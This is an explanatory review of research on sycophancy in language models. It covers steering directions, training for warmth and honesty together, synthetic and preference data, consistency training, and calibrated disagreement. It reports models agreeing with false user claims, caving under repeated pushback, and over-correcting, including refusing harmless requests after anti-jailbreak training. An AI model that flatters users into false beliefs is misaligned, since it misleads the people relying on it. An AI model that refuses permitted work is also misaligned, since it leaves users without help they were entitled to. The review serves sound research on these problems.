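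The models almost never agreed with false claims in the simple test, so the researchers steered them towards sycophancy. The main results show that false agreement can be added without adding praise, which is not quite the same as removing it and keeping everything else. The separation was also weaker in realistic conversations where a user kept pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in sooner, while steering towards genuine agreement hardly did. But both kinds of steering led to similar increases in how often the model changed its position.

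Other attempts to reduce sycophancy by steering have had mixed results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that could reliably control whether a model gives in to objections. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for sceptical characters achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction achieved by a direction made specifically for sycophancy, and the models stayed accurate when the user was right.

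### Why separate traits can still move together

Separate directions make it possible to change tone without changing agreement, but nothing in ordinary training keeps the two separate. Suppose that GPT-4o, while rewriting 100 corrections in a warmer style, turns five of them into partial agreement. A model that imitates all 100 will learn the tone and, to some extent, the agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, a check that could easily miss an uncommon fault.

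Agreement could rise even if every rewrite were accurate. Models first learn from human writing, in which people who want to sound kind often avoid contradicting each other. Training a model to sound kind may therefore also make it less likely to contradict users. Something similar may explain why Meta's models became more cheerful when Meta rewarded them for hearts.

Praise is also only one part of warmth, so a separate direction for praise doesn't guarantee one for patience or sympathy. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues studied warmth as a whole in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026). They had AI models write answers to 1,000 prompts in five tones, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the substance the same. In 503 cases the user believed something false, and a reviewing model found that none of the answers endorsed the belief.

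The researchers used the coldest and warmest answers to find a direction for warmth in the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. This direction overlapped with the one for sycophancy. They steered the model in several ways and measured how often it favoured the sycophantic or the warm option in multiple-choice questions.

| Steering | Favoured sycophantic option | Favoured warm option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
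| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both at once | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after removing the overlap | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth did not make the model more sycophantic, though it was already so sycophantic that an increase might have been hard to see. Reducing sycophancy, however, removed more than half of the model's warmth. Ogasawara and colleagues recovered some of that warmth by removing the overlap between the warmth and sycophancy directions. The result was still much colder than the original model, which suggests a connection that simple directions don't capture. If newer assistants behave the same way, a company that removes sycophancy may have to restore warmth to avoid complaints like those about GPT-5.

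Their answers in five tones would also be useful training data. If a model fine-tuned on the warm answers still agreed with more false beliefs, stray agreement in the rewritten responses could not fully explain this.

### Training for both at once

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, trained models to be empathetic, non-sycophantic, trustworthy and creative at the same time. They paired each prompt with a reference answer that had all the traits the situation called for and other answers that each lacked exactly one. For example, one of these might be kind and inventive but endorse the user's mistake. The reference answer would be kind too, so warmth could not explain why the other answer was ranked lower.

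A standard method would give every trait equal weight, which lets a model improve on the easy ones and neglect the rest. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights during training. Let loss_d measure how poorly the model distinguishes the reference answer from the one that lacks trait d. The training minimises the sum of (1 + λ_d) · loss_d, and after each step

new λ_d = old λ_d + 0.01 × (loss_d − 0.5),

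within fixed limits. If the loss for empathy is 0.6 and the loss for resisting sycophancy is 0.4, empathy gains weight and the other trait loses some.

Several AI judges scored the trained models against yes-or-no criteria. The researchers converted the verdicts to a log-odds scale, on which 0 means a typical judge would pass an answer on a typical criterion about half the time.

| | Llama 8B: resists sycophancy | Llama 8B: empathy | Qwen 4B: resists sycophancy | Qwen 4B: empathy |
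|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Equal weights | −4.8 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 3.8 |
| Adjusted weights | 5.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

With equal weights, Llama became slightly more empathetic and more sycophantic, even though the data penalised sycophancy. With adjusted weights, both models became more empathetic and less sycophantic, and kept their general reasoning ability. The models trained with SafeRLHF, an older method that treats some traits as the goal and others as limits, also improved on both traits and kept this ability. Combining empathy with honest disagreement therefore did not require the new method, although SafeRLHF did worse on creativity in Llama.

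The new method is also sensitive to its settings. When Wang and colleagues made the weights adjust ten times as fast, Qwen's score for resisting sycophancy fell from 14.5 to −2.0.

Another approach is to vary the tone by subject. Shi and colleagues trained models to be warm in emotional support, firm when a user pressed a doubtful view, and plain in mathematics. Llama resisted the user's opinion more often after training, rising from 3.7 to 9.6 per cent of the time. This was the largest gain among their fine-tuned models, but Llama still agreed with the user more than nine times in ten. The fixed categories are also a poor fit for someone who is both upset and mistaken, and needs warmth and a correction in the same reply.

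Either method can fail if the judge mistakes warmth for sycophancy. *FIGS* tested this with 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair shared a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reached the justified conclusion and the other endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's measure of validation flagged some of the warm replies that reached the justified conclusion. Training against such a measure would make an assistant colder but not necessarily more honest.

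### Whether users would like the result

None of these experiments had users rate a model trained to be both warm and honest. Shi and colleagues collected human ratings of empathy, but used them to check their automatic scorers, not to judge the trained models. We therefore don't know whether users would approve of such a model as much as they approve of a sycophantic one.

Some evidence suggests that users value the tone more than the agreement. In two studies in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Trust had almost no correlation with uncritical agreement (−0.01 and 0.02), but it rose with excitement (0.24 and 0.25) and fell with obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34). These are only correlations, and people who notice that a chatbot agrees uncritically may differ from those who don't. But a company might be able to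 keep an assistant lively and drop the fawning without losing trust.

Sun and Wang likewise found that a complimentary manner raised trust by making the model feel more like a person was present. But even their version that didn't adopt the user's view only presented both sides, without correcting the user. An assistant that has to correct people may seem less respectful, as Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version did.

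Deployed assistants are harder to study because outsiders usually can't examine their internal activity. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found similar directions in open models with up to 70 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that the separation holds in the much more heavily trained models that companies sell. Even if it does, a company would still need a training or steering method that uses it.

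Anthropic has reported signs of a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy in its own models. It gave three Claude models the beginnings of real conversations in which an older model may have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. Haiku 4.5 did so 37 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and Opus 4.5 10 per cent. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback. It says this pushback could feel excessive to users, and that it reduced the tendency in Opus. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of friendliness. Opus 4.5 also did very well on Anthropic's simulated audit of sycophancy, so a friendly model can do well in new conversations and still often fail to change course in one that is already sycophantic.

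After adding training data on personal guidance, Anthropic found half as much sycophancy in Opus 4.7's relationship advice as in Opus 4.6's, and sycophancy also fell in other subjects. To tell whether Opus 4.7 became less warm, Anthropic would need to compare how warm the two models seemed to the people they corrected.

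## Training on unwelcome truths and calibrated disagreement

Other researchers have described in more detail than Anthropic how to write training data that reduces sycophancy. In their examples, the user is usually wrong and the assistant doesn't agree. This training has made models better at resisting false claims, often with little loss of general knowledge. But models that learn only to resist can start rejecting corrections from users who are right, and most studies don't test for that.

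### Claims whose truth does not depend on the user

*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this remedy, using Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, the versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training had made the smallest model repeat the user's opinion 26 per cent more often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones. The researchers suggest that the instruction data may not have distinguished users' opinions from their instructions.

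To supply that distinction, they turned labelled text from 17 public datasets into claims. For example, a film review labelled as positive gives a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) and a false one (it is not positive sentiment). A program put each claim into a fixed template in which an invented professor of linguistics agrees or disagrees with it. The model was then trained to give the answer that matched the label. The professor's opinion was unrelated to the truth, so the model couldn't get the answers right by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the professor.

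The researchers also removed from the training data any claim that the model got wrong when nobody had given an opinion. If the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the training examples show only that the correct answer sometimes matches the professor's and sometimes doesn't, so the model may learn to guess. A model with 62 billion parameters did almost perfectly on a later test with this filtering and behaved erratically without it.

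Training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the size of the model. Afterwards the models repeated the user's opinion 4.7 to 10 per cent less often on questions with no correct answer. The larger models improved much more on 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. After training, the larger models rejected them in both cases, although the training data contained no arithmetic, while the smallest model accepted every one. Scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability did not fall.

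All the sums were false, so the test couldn't detect over-correction. Wei and colleagues also considered testing true sums, but the models couldn't reliably recognise those even when no user opinion was given. Confirming that 49 + 48 equals 97 is harder than rejecting an answer of 2 million.

The template also teaches the model that an expert's opinion on their own subject is worthless, because the professor has a doctorate in linguistics and the prompt presents each claim as one about linguistics. This is true of the invented professors but not of most real ones.

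### Ranking a correction above agreement

A model can learn much the same lesson from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to a mistaken user, and training favours the correct but unwelcome one over the agreeable but false one.

If the user were mistaken in every preference pair, the model could learn simply to disagree. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, a 2026 paper, describes preventing this by writing two pairs for each trivia question. For example, when the question is which month Napoleon died in, the preferred response corrects a user who believes it was June and agrees with a user who correctly believes it was May. In the second case, the rejected response wrongly objects. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 such pairs. They also trained control models on the same prompts after randomly swapping preferred and rejected responses, to separate the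 effect of the preferences from that of further training.

*TD-DPO* (2026) tests a new training method on a dataset that likewise mixes correct and incorrect user suggestions. The method beat its strongest competitor by 1.92 per cent in accuracy. The paper notes that the two responses in each pair differ mainly in which option they choose, so the task is closer to picking an answer than to judging fine differences in wording. Personal advice often depends on such differences. For example, two replies about investing in a friend's restaurant might be identical except that one mentions the missing accounts.

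The source of the responses also matters. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic because a large, agreeable model had written many of its preferred responses. Blank and colleagues searched part of OLMo 3's training data for phrases that users write when they object, such as "that's not what I asked". The pairs they found differed in general quality and were unrelated to agreement. A company that uses an agreeable model to write its preferred corrections might therefore make the trained model more agreeable too. Taking both responses from the model being trained avoids this problem.

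### The same answer with and without the cue

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) train a model on its own answers. They first ask it a plain multiple-choice question. They then add a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to give the same answer it gave without the cue. Nobody has to write the target answers, and the data never goes out of date because each new model produces its own.

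A second version of the method works on the model's internal activity. Let h stand for the activity as the model reads a prompt. Training reduces the average of

‖h(question with cue) − h₀(question without cue)‖²,

where h₀ is the activity before training began. The average runs over all layers of the model and over the stretch of text at the end that the two prompts share. An experiment without any training had suggested that this might work. When the researchers copied the activity from the plain question into a small model as it read the version with the cue, it avoided sycophancy 86 per cent of the time, up from 49.

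They compared both versions with two alternatives. One used preference pairs that favored the model's answer without the cue over its answer with the cue. The other was ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. In the table, "resists" is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's suggested wrong answer, and "accuracy" is the percentage it got right without a cue.

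| | Gemma 3 27B: resists | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| Consistent answers | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| Consistent internal activity | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| Preference pairs | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |
| Older model's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |

Consistency training made Gemma much more resistant to sycophancy without lowering its accuracy. Flash had less room to improve, and its resistance rose by about three points while its accuracy fell by about one. Training Flash to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy by 24 points and made it more sycophantic.

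A remedy that works on a small model can backfire on a larger one. Training on preference pairs was the best method for the smallest model in the study, raising its resistance from 48.9 to 72 per cent, but it made Flash nearly twice as likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Irpan and colleagues don't explain why. Flash already ignored the cue most of the time, so in many pairs both responses may have given the same correct answer. If the researchers kept those pairs, training would have pushed Flash away from some good responses.

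Consistency training is attractive because, unlike the agreement penalty, it doesn't require a judgement about whether the user is right. But it assumes that the model's answer to the plain question is good. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to keep giving it. The cues in this experiment always pointed to a wrong option, so the results don't show what the trained models would do with a correct suggestion. The researchers acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. When they trained Flash in the same way to resist jailbreaks, it answered 73 per cent of a set of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98 per cent.

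Removing the user's view from a personal question is also hard. A company could delete "I think I was right" from a description of a quarrel, but the rest would still be one person's account. It might instead retell the quarrel from the partner's side and train the model to reach compatible conclusions from both versions, but someone would have to invent the partner's account.

### How much an objection should count

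Under calibrated disagreement, a model should revise its answer in proportion to how strongly a user's objection indicates that the answer was wrong. This is a better standard than ignoring users' opinions, which is right only if those opinions contain no information.

Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and that users object to 20 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. When a user objects, Bayes' rule gives

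P(right, given the objection) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%.

In 100 such cases, the model is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Users object to 16 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 16 of the 28 objections are mistaken. When a user objects, the model should keep its answer, say that it is now much less sure, and check if it can. Giving in would make it wrong more often than right, but repeating the answer with its original confidence would overstate how likely it is to be right.

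The objection divides the odds that the model is right by three, here from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3. A model that started 99 per cent sure should still be 97 per cent sure, but one that started at 60 per cent should fall to 33 per cent and stop defending its answer. The cutoff for defending it is a starting confidence of 75 per cent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests a system prompt that includes the instruction "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back". With these numbers, that is good advice for a model that is 80 per cent sure but not for one that is 60 per cent sure.

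The right response also depends on who is objecting and what they are objecting to. The numbers in this table are also invented, and the model is 80 per cent sure in every case.

| Who objects | Share of right answers they object to | Share of wrong answers they object to | Confidence after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 20% | 60% | 57% |
| Specialist in the subject | 5% | 80% | 20% |
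| Someone told they were at fault in a quarrel | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Someone who objects at random | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Most people probably dislike being told that they were at fault, whether or not they were, so their objection is weak evidence that they weren't. A new fact about the quarrel could still change the model's answer completely.

Repeating an objection should have little effect on the model's confidence, because someone who has objected once is likely to do so again whether or not they are right. If the model treated a second objection from the ordinary user as fresh evidence, its confidence would drop from 57 to 31 per cent. A model that gives in on the third attempt is usually responding to persistence rather than evidence.

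### Measuring departures from the standard

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to test how models respond to opinions. They ask a model how likely an outcome is before and after it is given a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. From these answers they calculate what the model's second estimate should have been, and compare that with the estimate it gave. The method doesn't need a known correct answer, so they could apply it to moral judgements as well as to predictions about how a conversation would end.

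They then add an opinion, either from a named stranger or from the user. Anyone's opinion may be evidence, so they count as sycophancy only the amount by which the model shifts further towards the user's opinion than towards the stranger's. In Llama 3.2 3B this extra shift was about 0.62 on the log-odds scale, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 65 per cent. In GPT-4o mini it was under 0.08, enough to move the same estimate only to 52 per cent. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 towards the stranger's opinion, so a simpler test that compared the user's opinion with no opinion would have counted about five times as much of the shift as sycophancy.

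The comparison with a stranger isn't perfect. A user may know more about their own situation, so some of the extra shift could be justified.

The comparison with Bayes' rule is harder to interpret. Even when nobody had offered an opinion, the models' stated beliefs typically differed from the calculated ones by about 30 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion usually increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and reduced it when the model had underreacted. This pattern largely follows from how the error is measured, because the calculated belief leaves out the user's opinion. A model that sensibly deferred to a specialist could therefore score worse.

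Atwell and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 600 of its own most consistent estimates. The extra shift towards the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards the stranger rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had mostly stopped favouring the user, but it had started deferring to other people's opinions too. Training on preference pairs instead had smaller effects, reducing the extra shift to 0.41 and raising the shift towards the stranger to 0.29.

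### Learning to accept corrections as well as resist them

A model can come closer to calibrated disagreement if its training includes examples in which the other person is right. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) produced such examples in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* by having two small language models argue about trivia questions. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, such as one that gave in and one that held firm, and each started its own branch of the argument. A reply earned a point if it contained the right answer, plus the points earned by all later replies that branched from it. A reply that said only "I disagree" could therefore score well if later replies reached the right answer.

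The researchers paired replies that responded to the same turn but supported different answers, and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained some models only on examples of resisting, some only on examples of accepting, and some on equal numbers of both. They then tested the models on new arguments, half in which the model had given the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one, and half in which the model was wrong and its partner was right. The table shows how often the model ended up with the right answer.

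| Model and training | Started right | Started wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 70B, accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama 70B, resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 70B, both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B, resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
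| Mistral 7B, both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |

Resistance training alone made both Llama and Mistral far worse at accepting valid corrections. It also didn't help Llama keep its right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training made Llama better at both keeping right answers and accepting valid corrections. Mistral did better overall after balanced training, but it accepted fewer valid corrections than it had before training.

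The risk of over-correction is worth taking only if enough objections are mistaken. By these figures, Mistral would do better with resistance training than with balanced training only if more than about three-quarters of the objections it received were wrong, compared with 57 per cent in the worked example above.

The usual sycophancy test would have missed this difference. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues challenged the original Llama with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell from 73 to 40 per cent. The same challenge hardly changed the accuracy of either trained model, but the model with balanced training was right 73 per cent of the time and the one trained only to resist about 43 per cent.

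The researchers also examined how a smaller Llama model with balanced training decided whether to give way. They could predict its decision 96 per cent of the time from the probability it gave to its own answer and the probability it gave to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference. This result is encouraging, since a user's forcefulness is weak evidence. But it also means the method relies on what the model already knows, so it would help little with users' quarrels. The arguments in this study were also between models, and people may argue differently.

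*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests over-correction more directly. In its test, a user tentatively suggests the right answer to each of 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the suggestion 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Llama 2 without this training, when reasoning step by step, accepted slightly more suggestions than the trained version (75 per cent against 72) but was poor at resisting wrong ones. The ideal rate isn't necessarily 100 per cent, because a model that accepted every tentative suggestion would also accept wrong ones.

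### Side effects and what researchers measured

Researchers disagree about whether a model can get better at both resisting unsupported pressure and accepting real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes the two and finds that remedies often improve one but worsen the other, even when training targets both. Giving in to pressure and changing an answer because of evidence rely on overlapping parts of the model, and the directions that steer them partly coincide. Removing the overlap gave only modest improvements, which varied between models.

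This seems to conflict with the gains in Llama and with *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which found separate directions for false and true agreement. But that separation was weaker when a user kept pressing a claim, which is closer to the situation here. The conflict may also depend on the task, since a trivia answer is easier to check against memory than new evidence is.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes that most studies count only the right answers that a model abandons when challenged, so it also counts the wrong answers that the model corrects. The balance between the two depends on how much the model may write before answering. Even "Are you sure?" can help a model that has room to check its work. Blank and colleagues allowed only ten tokens in one test, enough for a single letter, which makes answers easy to score but leaves no room for reconsidering. A company that relied on such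 a test might train its assistant not to reconsider its answers when challenged, even when doing so would correct a mistake.

The three studies that give the fullest account of their training methods measured different side effects.

| | Resisting false claims | Accepting true claims | Accuracy without pressure | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Tested | Not tested | No loss on general benchmarks | Not tested |
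| Irpan and colleagues, consistency training | Tested | Not tested | Between 2.5 points lower and 1.9 higher | Not tested |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, Llama 70B | Tested | Tested | No loss on trivia with balanced training, a large loss with resistance training | Not tested |

None of the three measured whether longer answers became less helpful, for instance because the model added needless objections. They also didn't ask people to rate the trained models, so the effect on user satisfaction is unknown. The closest evidence is Naveed and Fain's finding that users were less satisfied with an accuracy-first assistant than with the ordinary version. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, and a model trained on balanced examples might annoy people less because it would concede when they were right.

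A company could find out whether training against sycophancy had made its model over-correct by running an A/B test and checking a sample of the conversations to see who was right. If ratings fell only where users were wrong, the company would know roughly how much honesty lowers its ratings. If they also fell where users were right, the model would probably be over-correcting. Users' ratings would then help to detect over-correction, as long as the company didn't choose the model by its overall score.

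### Who decides what counts as an unwelcome truth

Wei and colleagues could take the truth of each claim from an existing label. They also counted it as an improvement when their models agreed less often with users' political opinions, which have no such label. For these opinions, training can aim for answers that don't depend on who is asking. Consistency training can do this without anyone declaring a political view to be true, but it makes the model's answer to the plain question the standard, so a model that favoured the same party with every user would pass.

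The test based on Bayes' rule has the same limitation. Atwell and colleagues describe it as a standard of coherence, not moral correctness, so a model could start from a prejudice and still update it flawlessly. One of their datasets is about whether actions are socially acceptable, which can depend on the country. A single verdict may therefore not suit everyone, since "That was rude of you" might be an unwelcome truth for one user and false for another.

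Preference pairs make the problem harder to avoid, because one response has to be marked as better. Suppose six out of ten annotators think a user was to blame for a quarrel. If the company follows the majority, the model learns to state as fact something that four in ten people would dispute. Recording the split as six votes to four is more accurate, but strong training would still push the model towards blaming the user. It would be better to write a third response that explains why people would disagree, and rank it above the other two.

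A company could also focus training on unwelcome truths that hold no matter who was to blame. For example, the assistant may have heard only one side of a quarrel, a lease may allow the landlord to raise the rent, or a friend seeking investment in a restaurant may not have shown anyone the accounts. Annotators who disagree about the quarrel or the investment can still agree that a good answer mentions these facts.

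That approach would leave out some of what a candid friend might say, such as that the user owes somebody an apology. It could also do harm if the assistant responded to a description of violence at home by saying it had heard only one side. For cases like these, a company needs people with relevant experience to write and check the examples. They won't always agree, so the company should publish some of the examples along with its general principles. Outsiders can't tell from a principle such as "avoid sycophancy" which users the company has decided to contradict.
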